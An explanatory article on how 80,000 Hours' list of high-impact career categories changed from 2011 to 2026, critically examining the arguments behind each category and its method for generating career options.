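# 80,000 Hours' Categories of High-Impact Careers

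## The five categories and how the list has changed since 2011

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches how people can do good through their careers, and offers free articles, podcasts, a job board and one-to-one advice. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011, when they were about to graduate and could find little guidance that compared jobs by how much they help the world. The name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible. Its advice is for a fairly narrow group. The 2022 *Starter guide* describes its readers as people with college degrees in rich, mostly English-speaking countries who want to make a positive impact the main focus of their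 careers. In 2023, the organisation said its career guide was aimed at the roughly 100,000 young adults in the English-speaking world most likely to have high-impact careers, and was written mainly for those aged 18 to 24.

### The current list

Many of these readers start out with a short list of jobs that do good, such as doctor, teacher or charity worker. To widen it, 80,000 Hours sorts the ways of contributing to a world problem into a few broad categories, which it also calls approaches. The current five appear in 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, the sixth part of its 2026 career guide:

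- Earning to give means taking a better-paid job that does no serious harm in order to donate a large part of the extra income to highly effective organisations. One example is a software engineer at Google who gives away half of a $250,000 salary.
- Communicating ideas means spreading important ideas that few people have taken up, whether through the media, through marketing for a nonprofit or by building a community. A journalist who covers neglected problems is in this category.
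- Research means investigating questions that matter for a major problem, in a university, nonprofit, think tank or company. A scientist looking for ways to develop vaccines faster is an example.
- Government and policy covers work inside government, party politics, and attempts to influence policy from outside. An official who reviews new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration belongs here.
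- Building organisations, or organisation-building, means helping an effective organisation start, run or grow. An operations manager at a charity does this, and so does a founder.

In the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours treats a person's expected impact as roughly the product of three factors: how pressing the problem is, how much the career path lets someone contribute to solving it, and how well the path suits that person. The categories concern the second factor. A pressing problem is large in scale, neglected by others and solvable. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to perform in a job compared with the typical person doing it. By this estimate, someone who moves to a problem 100 times more pressing, and to a path that allows ten times the contribution, increases their impact 1,000 times.

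80,000 Hours uses two more terms throughout its advice. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that improve a person's later options. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens because of someone's work and what would have happened without it. To illustrate this, 80,000 Hours imagines a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient regains consciousness but suffers permanent spinal damage, whereas the paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. The bystander directly saved a life, but the counterfactual impact was the spinal damage.

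One job can fall under several categories. A teacher might develop new teaching methods (research), tell students about pressing problems (communicating ideas), and tutor privately and donate the fees (earning to give).

### From five types to four approaches

80,000 Hours has grouped careers into about five categories since its first year. Its *7 strategies for having an impact with your career* lists the "five types of careers" that the staff originally used: research, improver, innovator, earner to give and advocate. *Our strategic review May 2014* lists the same five, but with "influencing" in place of advocate. In 2012 the staff planned to write a profile of each type, as part of a research programme that they later judged to be far more than they could do well.

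The "7 strategies" page is undated but was probably written in 2014 or 2015, because it links to a framework for comparing jobs and a step-by-step process for choosing one, and staff were still planning pages of that kind in May 2014. Five of its strategies continue the original types under new names: the researcher, the advocate, the philanthropist (who earns to give), the effective worker and the entrepreneur. The effective worker, who joins a well-run organisation that is short of some skill, looks like the old improver. The entrepreneur, who founds nonprofits or innovative companies, looks like the old innovator.

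The two additions were for people at the start of their careers. An experimenter tries several areas to learn what suits them. A self-developer has already narrowed their options and concentrates on building career capital. 80,000 Hours added them because over the previous year it had come to put more weight on a person's long-run potential.

The staff also said they chose strategies with some combination of a record of success among high-impact people, the potential for large-scale influence, influence that a person could redirect to whichever cause was most pressing, and a shortage of people already doing it. They considered but left out two other strategies. One was to join an influential field whose members care less about social impact, such as a group of scientists developing a risky technology, and look for easy ways to reduce the danger. The other was to take an unglamorous job near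 a high-impact person and amplify that person's work. The staff had not found concrete, widely applicable careers of either kind that differed enough from advocacy or from working at a good organisation. They were fairly confident that the five original strategies were useful, but much less confident about which was best or whether they had missed others. Policy had no clear place in the list at this stage, because a civil servant could have counted as either an advocate or an effective worker.

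80,000 Hours then turned its advice into a book, *80,000 Hours* (2016), whose contents remained its core guide until 2019. In the fourth chapter, Todd cut the list to four approaches: earning to give, advocacy, research and direct work. He dropped the experimenter and the self-developer from the list and covered their substance in separate chapters on career capital and on finding a career that fits. This arrangement was tidier, since trying out jobs and building skills are stages of a career that can lead to any of the other strategies.

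The effective worker and entrepreneur categories merged into direct work. Todd did not argue for the merger. His examples of direct work include a graphic designer freelancing for charities, people in operations roles, and two founders, Joey and Kate, who spent six months reviewing health programmes before setting up a charity to send text-message reminders about vaccinations in India. Todd also listed technology startups among the best ways to earn to give, and he put founders of startups and development charities under advocacy because they meet other influential people.

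Advocacy had become a very broad category. Todd defined it as promoting solutions to pressing problems, and the jobs he listed under it ranged from journalism and grant-making to management consulting. He ordered the jobs roughly by influence and put political and policy positions first. Policy therefore had a prominent place by 2016, but as a branch of advocacy.

### The 2018 article and its priority paths

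*The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2018, made policy its own category. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours gave the five categories as research in relevant areas, government and policy, work at effective nonprofits, "apply an unusual strength to a needed niche" and "otherwise, earn to give". The new list dropped advocacy as a heading and narrowed direct work to work at effective nonprofits, so no heading named founders.

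The unusual-strength category was new and was for people whose best skill lay outside the usual recommendations. 80,000 Hours reasoned that excellence in one field often brings opportunities in others, and that a community working together needs a few experts in each of many subjects. The category also served the list's overall purpose of giving almost every graduate at least one good option. 80,000 Hours said it published a new list to put its main conclusions in one place, because its views had changed a lot and public perceptions had not caught up.

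Beside the categories stood a second list in a different format. A priority path is a specific career that 80,000 Hours singles out as especially valuable for people who suit it. There were ten:

1. AI policy and strategy
2. AI safety technical research
3. Grant-making in top problem areas
4. Jobs at organisations that belong to the effective altruism movement
5. Managing operations for groups that work on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism
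6. Global priorities research, which asks which problems matter most
7. Strategy and research on biological risks
8. Specialising in China
9. Earning to give in quantitative trading
10. Research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

A category names a way of contributing, while most of the priority paths also specify the problem to work on. The categories were for almost all graduates, whereas 80,000 Hours called the priority paths "extremely competitive" and later described them as advice for unusually high achievers. The priority paths strongly influenced whom the organisation tried to help. In a later statement of what it would and would not provide, 80,000 Hours said it did not focus on serving people who could make an impactful career change but not in or near a priority path.

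The five headings of 2018 still organised the 2021 edition of 80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far*. By then, the organisation had replaced the book as its main guide with a more serious series of articles on its "key ideas". The 2022 *Starter guide* collects that series and is structured around four factors: the problem, the solution, personal fit and leverage. Leverage is how much a career path multiplies the contribution of a typical person who takes it, for instance by mobilising money or attention. To gain leverage, 80,000 Hours recommended government and policy, careers that mobilise others, such as the media, support for people or organisations that already have leverage, and donations or community-building. Together with research, which the guide covered under solutions, these are close to the present five categories.

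### The present five

The current list dates from 2023, when 80,000 Hours revived the structure of the old book, motivated more by readers than by the categories. Time spent on its site had fallen more than it expected after the switch to the key ideas series. Its user survey also suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely than others to have found and used the older, more informal guide. After a quiet launch of the new version in May 2023, total weekly reading time on the site rose by about 30%. This is evidence for the guide's tone and format, but has little bearing on whether five categories are better than four.

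*Which jobs help people the most?*, the relevant part of 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide, split the book's advocacy approach into two categories: communicating ideas, and government and policy. Community-building went under communicating ideas. Direct work became organisation-building, which brought founders back under a heading that describes what they do. 80,000 Hours said the new sections explained why these careers could be high impact, but did not say why it drew the boundaries where it did. One plausible reason is that the old advocacy heading grouped journalists with civil servants, even though they need different skills and enter by different routes.

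The list no longer has categories for unusual strengths or direct work. In place of the unusual-strength category, 80,000 Hours told readers that the categories "aren't intended to be comprehensive", and gave information security as an example of a valuable career that fits none of them well. An article on its site in August 2026 still included the idea of using an unusual strength. Under the four approaches of 2016, a teacher's work with students counted as direct work. The 2026 guide uses the same example and still labels the teaching "direct impact", but it has no category of that name. A nurse or teacher who contributes mainly through the service itself now falls outside the list, unless the job also involves research, communication or donations.

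The 2026 guide keeps the five categories in the same order. It now lists entrepreneurship as one of the ordinary roles in organisation-building, alongside management, operations, finance, law and human resources.

| Version | Categories | Place of policy | Place of founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, "five types" | Research, improver, innovator, earner to give, advocate | None of its own | Innovator |
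| About 2014–15, "7 strategies" | Researcher, effective worker, entrepreneur, philanthropist, advocate; early on, experimenter and self-developer | None of its own | Entrepreneur |
| 2016–17 book | Earning to give, advocacy, research, direct work | Under advocacy | Mainly direct work |
| 2018 article | Research, government and policy, effective nonprofits, unusual strength in a needed niche, otherwise earning to give | Own category | None of its own |
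| 2023 and 2026 guides | Earning to give, communicating ideas, research, government and policy, building organisations | Own category | Building organisations |

### Earning to give: same list, different emphasis

In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours described each of the five categories as a valuable skill set. Its separate list of skills to build early in a career does not quite match them. As of April 2024, that list included policy and politics, organisation-building, research and communicating ideas, followed by software and tech, engineering, experience with an emerging power, and expertise relevant to a top problem. It omitted earning to give, probably because earning to give is a way to use income, which almost any well-paid skill can produce. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours included earning to give in a different list, as one of eight "other top paths" that came after eight AI-focused careers.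 This order is consistent with its 2025 decision to concentrate on advanced AI.

Earning to give has been in every version of the main list since 2011, so the lists alone barely show how far 80,000 Hours has moved away from it. It was one of the basic ideas the founders campaigned for in the early days, and the BBC, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mail* covered it. The emphasis began to change in about 2015. By the time of the book, Todd was correcting readers who thought earning to give was the organisation's top recommendation, and arguing that advocacy was typically better. He pointed out that several very large foundations had money for evidence-based health charities but too few projects to fund. In 2018 80,000 Hours added the word "otherwise" to the entry, although quantitative trading was still a priority path. In 2023 it estimated that only about 10% of the people it advised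 one-to-one should earn to give. It now describes the category as a baseline that many people could follow with good results but most of its readers could improve on.

The order of the categories is a poor guide to this, because earning to give comes first in the 2016, 2023 and 2026 versions. A better guide is a table in all three that compares a nonprofit's chief executive with Jeff, a Google engineer who donated half his salary. The table lists the direct impact of Jeff's engineering work as "positive" in 2016 but "neutral" in 2023 and 2026. Jeff left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics, and he now expects to do more good through that work than through his donations.

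80,000 Hours began to retreat from earning to give well before the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder it had featured as a model of that path. The collapse led 80,000 Hours to put more emphasis on avoiding harm.

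## Why each category is thought to increase a person's contribution

80,000 Hours multiplies its three factors together, so errors in them multiply too. Its example of a 1,000-fold gain assumes that the new problem is 100 times more pressing and that the path allows ten times the contribution. If the true figures were 20 times and twice, the gain would be 40-fold, and the estimate would be 25 times too high even though each of those two factors was only five times too high. If the person were also half as good at the new work as at the old, the gain would fall to 20-fold.

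The figure for how pressing a problem is comes from a multiplication of its own. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, went through it in a podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *How to have a positive impact with your career* (2024):

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

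The formula's terms are the problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because an extra person adds 10% to a group of ten but only 0.1% to a group of 1,000. The percentages cancel when the terms are multiplied, so the formula is true by definition. Hilton nonetheless called it "practically impossible" to apply properly because quantities such as scale are so hard to estimate. He recommended using the factors as rules of thumb.

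The five categories are ways of gaining leverage. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* defines leverage as roughly the value of the resources a person can put towards their chosen solutions, whether other people, money or their own labour. 80,000 Hours compares paths by the progress a typical extra person would make, to keep personal fit out of the comparison. One path offers twice the opportunity of another if one such person makes as much progress in it as two would in the other.

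Its standard example of low leverage is medicine. Greg Lewis, a doctor who worked with 80,000 Hours, estimated that a typical clinical doctor in the UK gives patients several hundred extra years of healthy life over a career, equivalent to saving several lives. A doctor can treat only a limited number of people. Lewis moved into health policy research, where one improvement could affect millions. But leverage increases harm as well as good. Hilton compared it to borrowing money to invest, which makes gains and losses larger.

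### Earning to give

Earning to give is thought to increase a person's contribution partly because some effective organisations can easily find enthusiastic staff but cannot afford to hire them. In the 2012 comparison, the Google engineer Jeff Kaufman donates $125,000, which covers the $65,000 salary of a nonprofit's chief executive almost twice, and keeps another $125,000 to live on. Few people give away more than a few per cent of their income, so the charity would probably not have received the money otherwise. Donors can also switch to a new problem more easily than employees can change jobs.

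This ratio depends on which salary Kaufman's donation is compared with. 80,000 Hours took its figure from a survey in which the median chief executive earned between $50,000 and $75,000, but almost half of the large nonprofits in that survey paid more than $150,000. His donation would not have covered one chief executive's salary at those nonprofits. A salary also measures only what an employee costs. If a charity has enough money but cannot find anyone good to run it, enough money to pay a second chief executive would be of little use.

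Changing circumstances helped persuade Kaufman to leave Google for pandemic detection. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that effective altruism now had substantially more funding, so earning to give mattered less. He had also long doubted whether people working on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, could tell if they were making progress, but he now thought that in several areas they could. At the observatory he began by writing code and analysing data, and later took charge of the project. He prefers this work to donating because he believes the project is much shorter of talent than of money. This is his own judgement, but he is unusually well placed to make it because he has done both.

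He left Google in June 2022. That November, FTX, one of the biggest funders of effective altruism, filed for bankruptcy. The supply of donations can therefore change within months, and the value of earning to give changes with it.

FTX also showed how badly earning to give can go wrong. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an undergraduate at MIT in 2012 when MacAskill advised him to earn to give (Crary 2023). He later amassed tens of billions of dollars, which he intended to donate to causes such as pandemic prevention. Judged by planned donations alone, his career would have been one of the best 80,000 Hours had ever featured. But FTX had taken billions from its customers' deposits to bail out an associated hedge fund, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

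80,000 Hours now advises against taking a job that does significant harm, however much the person could donate, or one that seems morally wrong, even if its benefits appear to outweigh its harms. It thinks most people who earn to give have neutral or slightly beneficial jobs, such as being a surgeon or an engineer on Google Maps.

Todd used to be more permissive. In a debate in Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (2012), he and Sebastian Farquhar, a member of 80,000 Hours, defended taking even a controversial job such as trading wheat. They argued that if an altruist turned it down, someone less ethical would probably take it. The same reasoning reduces the credit due to a charity worker, since someone else could do that job too. Todd's undergraduate thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), showed that this was too simple, because the person who misses out on the job takes another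 one and displaces someone else, and so on down a chain. Anyone who relies on replaceability has to estimate the effect at each step. The current advice on harmful jobs has the advantage of not requiring these estimates.

Pete Mills, a socialist critic, argued the other side of the 2012 debate. Todd and Farquhar had calculated that a moderately successful donor could save more than 2,000 lives. Mills argued that, given such a figure, other careers could hardly be more than an "afterthought". Todd and Farquhar replied that people still have to choose, and that someone who cannot estimate the benefits of a career has no good reason to prefer it. They added that a donor could pay several campaigners, although becoming a campaigner would be better if equally skilled ones were scarce. In the final reply, Mills asked what the expected value of the civil rights movement or the campaign for universal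 suffrage had been.

Kaufman took Todd and Farquhar's side. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, Kaufman (2012) calculated that someone who gave away $40,000 a year for 50 years would save 1,000 lives at $2,000 each. He said the number was his best guess and that he was not certain of it.

This answers the complaint about false precision well, but the complaint about bias less well. It is much easier to make a best guess about malaria nets than about a political movement, so people who compare numbers may still neglect movements. 80,000 Hours has since steered most of its readers away from the option that is easiest to count, which Mills did not expect. His wider complaint, that 80,000 Hours reduces political change to a choice of individual careers, is harder to answer with a list of careers. In *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, Mouser (2023) makes a related argument against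 relying too heavily on donations to the most effective charities. Mouser argues that people who always pursue the next measurable gain can end up without any long-term political strategy.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 10% of its advisees should earn to give, but it gave no calculation. Several years earlier, Todd had guessed that the same proportion would be best for effective altruists as a whole. He thought the highest-earning tenth might expect to make about $1 million a year in the long run, enough for each to fund about ten people, and that large donors would provide more. Such a figure describes what a community needs, and an individual may have good reasons to depart from it. 80,000 Hours thinks earning to give is more attractive for people who suit a high-earning job but not the other paths, who have a family to support, or who care about a problem that is especially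 short of money.

### Communicating ideas

80,000 Hours introduces communication by comparing someone who earns to give with someone who persuades two other people to do so. It says the persuader probably does about twice as much good. This is correct if the two would not have earned to give otherwise, and if each gives as much as the persuader would have. But if each already had a 50% chance of earning to give, one of the two would have done so anyway, on average. The persuader has then added one donor, the same as by earning to give in person. If the chance was 75%, the persuader has added only half a donor on average.

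Persuasion has the advantage that talking to two friends does not take a whole career, so someone can also earn to give. 80,000 Hours similarly says that people can communicate ideas alongside almost any job, as Rosa Parks did while working as a seamstress.

80,000 Hours has two broader arguments for this category. The first is that ideas spread quickly, so a small group can start a social movement or change public opinion. The second is that good advocacy is scarce, because the market rewards ideas that draw large audiences, which are often not the most important ones, and because promoting an unpopular view is unpleasant. Martin Luther King, for example, had a net favourability of −25% in 1966.

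How much mobilising others helps depends on the problem. Almost everyone already knows about breast cancer, so researchers can probably do more about it than campaigners can. In its article on leverage, 80,000 Hours also concedes that some attempts to mobilise others produce less than a year of extra effort for each year spent on them. It suggested that perhaps 10–20% of its readers should try, since people are also needed to do the work being promoted.

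### Research

The best argument for research is that people can copy a discovery almost for free. A surgeon has to operate on each patient separately, whereas a new treatment developed by one researcher can help patients everywhere. Later researchers also build on earlier discoveries.

People have little financial incentive to do research because many of its benefits arrive too late for a patent to protect them. Alan Turing, for example, made no money from the computer. 80,000 Hours inferred in 2023 that fundamental research should be more neglected than applied research because it is harder to commercialise. However, applied research is often more urgent and can produce tools, such as the microscope, that speed up other research, so 80,000 Hours did not conclude that fundamental research is better.

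80,000 Hours also points out that only about 0.1% of people are researchers. If so few people produce a large share of progress, each must contribute a lot on average. But this average doesn't show how much one more researcher would add, and a small minority may account for most of it, as citation counts suggest. In one study that 80,000 Hours cites, 47% of articles in a large database had never received a citation and more than 80% had fewer than ten, while the top 0.01% had over 1,000. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that citations are an imperfect guide to usefulness, because researchers tend to cite whichever paper came first even when several people had the same idea.

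Because of this skew, 80,000 Hours makes its advice depend on ability. It thinks research is likely to be among the best options for someone who might be in the top 25% of researchers on a topic relevant to a pressing problem. However, students have to choose a career years before citations can show who did well.

### Government and policy

For policy careers, 80,000 Hours starts with the size of government budgets. It divides US federal spending among progressively smaller groups of officials, and argues that someone who helped spend such sums a couple of per cent better would free up millions of dollars. The last column below shows the product of 80,000 Hours' figures. The Senior Executive Service consists of top career officials.

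| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person per year | Number × budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $1.61 trillion |
| Employees in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $1.70 trillion |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $1.70 trillion |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $1.70 trillion |

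All four rows divide roughly the same money. The $425 million per political appointee is the total budget shared among 4,000 people, as if the other 2.3 million employees had no influence over it. The figures are also averages, and some appointees control far more money than others. A 2% improvement to $425 million would be worth $8.5 million a year, but if an appointee, a senior official and an analyst all had to agree to it, they cannot each claim the full amount. Money for one programme usually comes from another, so an official who backs the wrong one does harm.

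On the other hand, budgets leave out much of what governments do. Only a government can ban battery cages or sign a treaty. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Frances Kelsey, who joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and had to review thalidomide a month later. She insisted on more tests, despite pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. Her case is good evidence that one official in the right position can matter enormously, although nobody knows what another reviewer would have done.

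### Building organisations

Someone who makes an organisation of 100 people several per cent more efficient has in effect added several staff, and the improvement may last after that person leaves. For this reason, 80,000 Hours recommends joining organisations that are already very effective and warns against trying to rescue struggling ones. Clare Donaldson was the third employee of the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that presents governments and manufacturers with evidence of lead in paint. 80,000 Hours credits her work with persuading Malawi's government to enforce its existing rules, and by 2024 almost all paint on sale there was free of lead.

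To compare this kind of work with donations, 80,000 Hours asked employers how much money would make up for losing someone they had recently hired. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported a median answer of $250,000 for a junior hire over three years, and some organisations gave figures above $10 million for a senior hire. Answers to the 2018 survey were similarly high. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) acknowledged that these figures seemed at odds with how slowly the same organisations were hiring.

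*Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a later 80,000 Hours article, discusses possible explanations. Most respondents had probably thought for only a couple of minutes and relied on intuition. Organisations that raise funds easily have little use for extra money, so they would want a lot of it to give up an employee. Keeping an employee also saves them from having to search for a replacement.

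But some of the high figures could be accurate. In an example from the same article, each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. Someone who produces $150,000 of value is then worth $50,000 to the organisation, while someone who produces $110,000 is worth only $10,000. The first hire is worth five times as much as the second, despite producing only 36% more.

A more recent survey separated the value of the person from the value of filling the job. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders. On average, they valued hiring their first-choice applicant rather than their second at $88,737 for a junior role and $455,278 for a senior one. They estimated that leaving the job empty would have cost them $272,222 and $1,450,000 respectively. By these estimates, the second choice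 would have provided most of the value of filling the post. Someone who could donate $125,000 a year, as Kaufman did, would give the organisation more in one year than the average advantage of its preferred junior applicant.

Even these figures are rough, because the answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a few high ones can pull up an average, and some respondents found the questions too hard. 80,000 Hours itself recommended against relying on the 2018 figures for career decisions. Yet in its 2026 guide it cites employers' willingness to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and concludes that being a key employee is probably better than earning to give. It also makes the more useful suggestion of asking the particular organisation whether it would prefer your work or your donations.

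### Turing, Zhdanov and typical results

80,000 Hours illustrates several of the categories with people who changed history, including Alan Turing. Turing's machines helped the Allies break German naval codes, and the historian B. J. Copeland concluded that without Turing and his group, the D-Day landings could have come perhaps a year later. 80,000 Hours multiplies that year by the war's roughly 10 million deaths a year, and says Turing may have played a major role in saving about 10 million lives. This estimate is right only if a later landing would have prolonged the whole war by a year, with people dying at the average rate. Turing also shares the credit with his colleagues.

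Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet official, lobbied the World Health Organization to begin eradicating smallpox. 80,000 Hours believes the campaign would otherwise have started much later, or possibly never. If someone else would eventually have started the campaign, Zhdanov's counterfactual impact is the number of deaths prevented by starting it earlier. That number excludes the 300–500 million people smallpox killed in the twentieth century, because eradication came too late to save them.

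Even if both men did as much good as 80,000 Hours thinks, it chose them because they succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people try to change health policy, and one of them saves 1,000 lives while the rest save none. The average is one life each and the typical result is zero, but anyone who reads only about the success will assume 1,000. To estimate what a newcomer can expect, 80,000 Hours would need to know how many people tried the same thing and failed. It has something close to this for doctors because health systems collect so much data. Hilton said nothing comparable exists for other careers, so readers of the guide compare an average doctor with an extraordinary mathematician.

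## How the categories are used to generate career options

*How to make career decisions*, the twelfth part of the 2026 guide, says that many of 80,000 Hours' most useful advising conversations begin with someone asking whether to do A or B and end with options C, D and E. The five categories help readers without an adviser with this option generation, the stage of a decision at which people list possible choices before comparing them. Anyone who tries to write down ideas under all five headings has to think about kinds of work they might otherwise have passed over.

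80,000 Hours has recommended using categories to generate career options since 2013. That January, its post *3 ways to broaden your career horizons* warned against narrow framing, which means considering too few options, aims or possible futures when making a decision. People favour jobs that come to mind easily, and their later ideas tend to resemble the first. They are also swayed by the years they have already invested, so someone five years into medical school is unlikely to look outside medicine. The post recommended dividing possible careers into categories and thinking of options in each, which gives people somewhere to start other than their first idea. In May, *Biases* suggested using 80,000 Hours' five types of career as the categories. Both posts said it would be even better to divide careers in several ways, and the January post also suggested sorting them by sector and by cause.

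### The procedure in the 2026 guide

The current procedure has six steps:

1. List two or three specific paths in each category, including some that would take a couple of years to reach.
2. If you already have a job, ask how you could use it in each of the five ways, for instance by advising an effective organisation or donating.
3. Find out what your chosen problems most need, by reading about them or asking experts.
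4. Look through 80,000 Hours' career reviews, which are articles that each assess one specific path.
5. Remove constraints. Imagine that you can't do anything on the list so far, that money is no object, or that you have no fear of failure. Ask other people for ideas, and try combining options.
6. Only then compare the options, perhaps by scoring each from 1 to 5 on three to seven factors.

80,000 Hours suggests starting with five factors when scoring options: career capital, personal fit, immediate impact (both the problem and the size of the contribution), supportive conditions (such as good colleagues and fair pay) and exploration value (how much a job would teach someone about a path that might turn out to be outstanding). For long-term options, readers can drop career capital and exploration value. 80,000 Hours tells readers to use the scores to check their thinking, rather than simply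 pick the highest, and then to investigate whatever they are most unsure about and take any remaining unease seriously.

It helps to start with a long list because ruling out a great option can mean losing years of good work, while looking into a bad one takes a few hours or weeks. The *Career Workbook*, a set of small-group exercises adapted from 80,000 Hours' career-planning series, therefore has participants list at least ten long-term paths before cutting the list to between three and six.

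### An invented example

Suppose a biology graduate wants to help prevent pandemics. She has a temporary job as a hospital laboratory technician and is considering a PhD in virology or a laboratory job at a vaccine company, both of which are research. The table shows how she would work through the first five steps, using made-up scores.

| Step | Options added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ideas | Virology PhD; laboratory job at a vaccine company | 2 |
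| Research | Data analyst on a project that monitors wastewater for new viruses | 3 |
| Government and policy | Trainee analyst at a public health agency; research assistant on biosecurity at a think tank | 5 |
| Communicating ideas | Science journalist; communications officer at a pandemic-prevention charity | 7 |
| Building organisations | Operations assistant at a similar charity; project manager for a university research group | 9 |
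| Earning to give | Data scientist at a technology company; consultant to drug companies | 11 |
| Present job | Move to the hospital's infection-control team | 12 |
| What the problem needs | Tester of masks and air filters, after an expert tells her that few people do this | 13 |
| Career reviews | Information security for laboratories | 14 |
| Removing constraints | Virology PhD with a placement in government | 15 |

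Most of the new options don't involve laboratory work. 80,000 Hours thinks people overestimate how much their degree limits their options, and cites a survey in which only 27% of graduates worked in an occupation that directly matched their subject. A biologist can often retrain within a year. Some of the 15 options would still be unrealistic for her, but she can find that out later.

She then picks four to score as next steps:

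| Option | Career capital | Immediate impact | Personal fit | Supportive conditions | Exploration value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health agency | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Wastewater project | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Think tank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Virology PhD | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

A one-point lead means very little, but she can use the scores to decide what to test. She gave herself a 2 for fit with the wastewater project because she has hardly ever written code. If she spends a few weekends analysing public data and finds that she deserves a 4, that option moves into first place with 19.

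The scores are much less useful as an estimate of how much good she would do. 80,000 Hours multiplies its main factors when it estimates impact, and says some paths may be over ten times better than others. A scale from 1 to 5 can't show a tenfold difference, and adding the scores lets a pleasant office offset a large loss of impact.

### Evidence on narrow framing

Most of the evidence comes from decisions other than career choices. In *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt (1998) examined 317 strategic decisions in organisations and recorded how many alternatives and criteria the managers considered. 80,000 Hours reports that when managers looked at more than one alternative, their organisations adopted the choice more often and people found it less disappointing. It also cites an earlier study by Nutt in which considering several alternatives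 could often double the adoption rate.

These managers were not assigned at random to consider one option or several. Those who looked at only one may have been in a crisis or already made up their minds. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) gives some reason to suspect this. It found that half of 356 decisions in American and Canadian organisations failed, and it traced the failures to managers limiting the search for alternatives, imposing solutions and using power to push their plans through. If the same managers tended to do all three, a longer list of options would have fixed only part of the problem. Whether an organisation adopts a plan is also a poor proxy for how well a career turns out.

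*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tests more directly what people overlook. In the first experiment, the researchers asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school and to write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a list of 28 and matched them to their own lists. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly had thought of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked, and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Of these students, 71% had overlooked at least one of their own five most important objectives, and 10% had overlooked the most important one.

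This is good evidence that people forget much of what they care about, even in a decision they have recently made. But an objective is something a person wants from a choice, such as a good location, while an option is something they could choose. The January 2013 post blurred this distinction when it once called MBA students' objectives "alternatives". The experiment supports listing the factors before scoring, but supports the categories only by analogy.

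The same researchers later tested category prompts in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They suggested that people store related ideas together in memory and have to make an effort to move from one group to another. Someone thinking about the short-run benefits of an internship will easily think of more of them, but may never get to the long-run ones. The researchers first asked 94 students to list what they wanted from a poster for their room, then asked them why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough. In the experiments that followed, giving people the names of categories helped them come up with more objectives, without lowering the quality. So did telling them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do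 better. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

This is the best support for 80,000 Hours' method, although it again concerns objectives. Students already know what they want from an internship, so a category name only has to remind them. But the biology graduate may never have heard of wastewater monitoring, in which case the word "research" can't remind her of it. To find such jobs she needs career reviews, experts and other people. 80,000 Hours cited work by Gettys and colleagues (1987) on how well people think of possible actions, and concluded that groups can produce a much wider range than individuals. It advised people to write their own lists before comparing them, because they easily fix on each other's ideas.

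Examples can cause the same trouble. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), whom 80,000 Hours cited in its January post, studied how pictures of examples led people solving a design problem to fixate on those examples. The 2026 guide prints examples beside every category, such as podcaster and journalist for communicating ideas, where readers are about to think of their own. Readers would probably do better to write ideas under the headings before reading the examples.

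Researchers have also studied ways of generating options rather than objectives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), for instance, is about starting from what people want. For someone who knows they want to work outdoors or close to home, that would work better than a list of five kinds of work. No published study appears to have tested 80,000 Hours' own categories. A simple test would ask some students for career ideas with the five headings and others without them, then count how many ideas each group still thought worth pursuing a month later.

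### The 2014 evaluation

80,000 Hours has instead measured whether its advice as a whole changes people's plans. In 2013 it began recording people's plans before and after it coached them. If someone's confidence in a career option shifted by more than 20%, it counted this as a significant plan change. By this measure, 10 of the 18 people who received in-depth coaching (56%) changed their plans, as did 7 of another 18 who had a single meeting (39%). In its May 2014 review, 80,000 Hours reported 107 significant plan changes since its founding, and over 30 of these people said its online content was the only cause.

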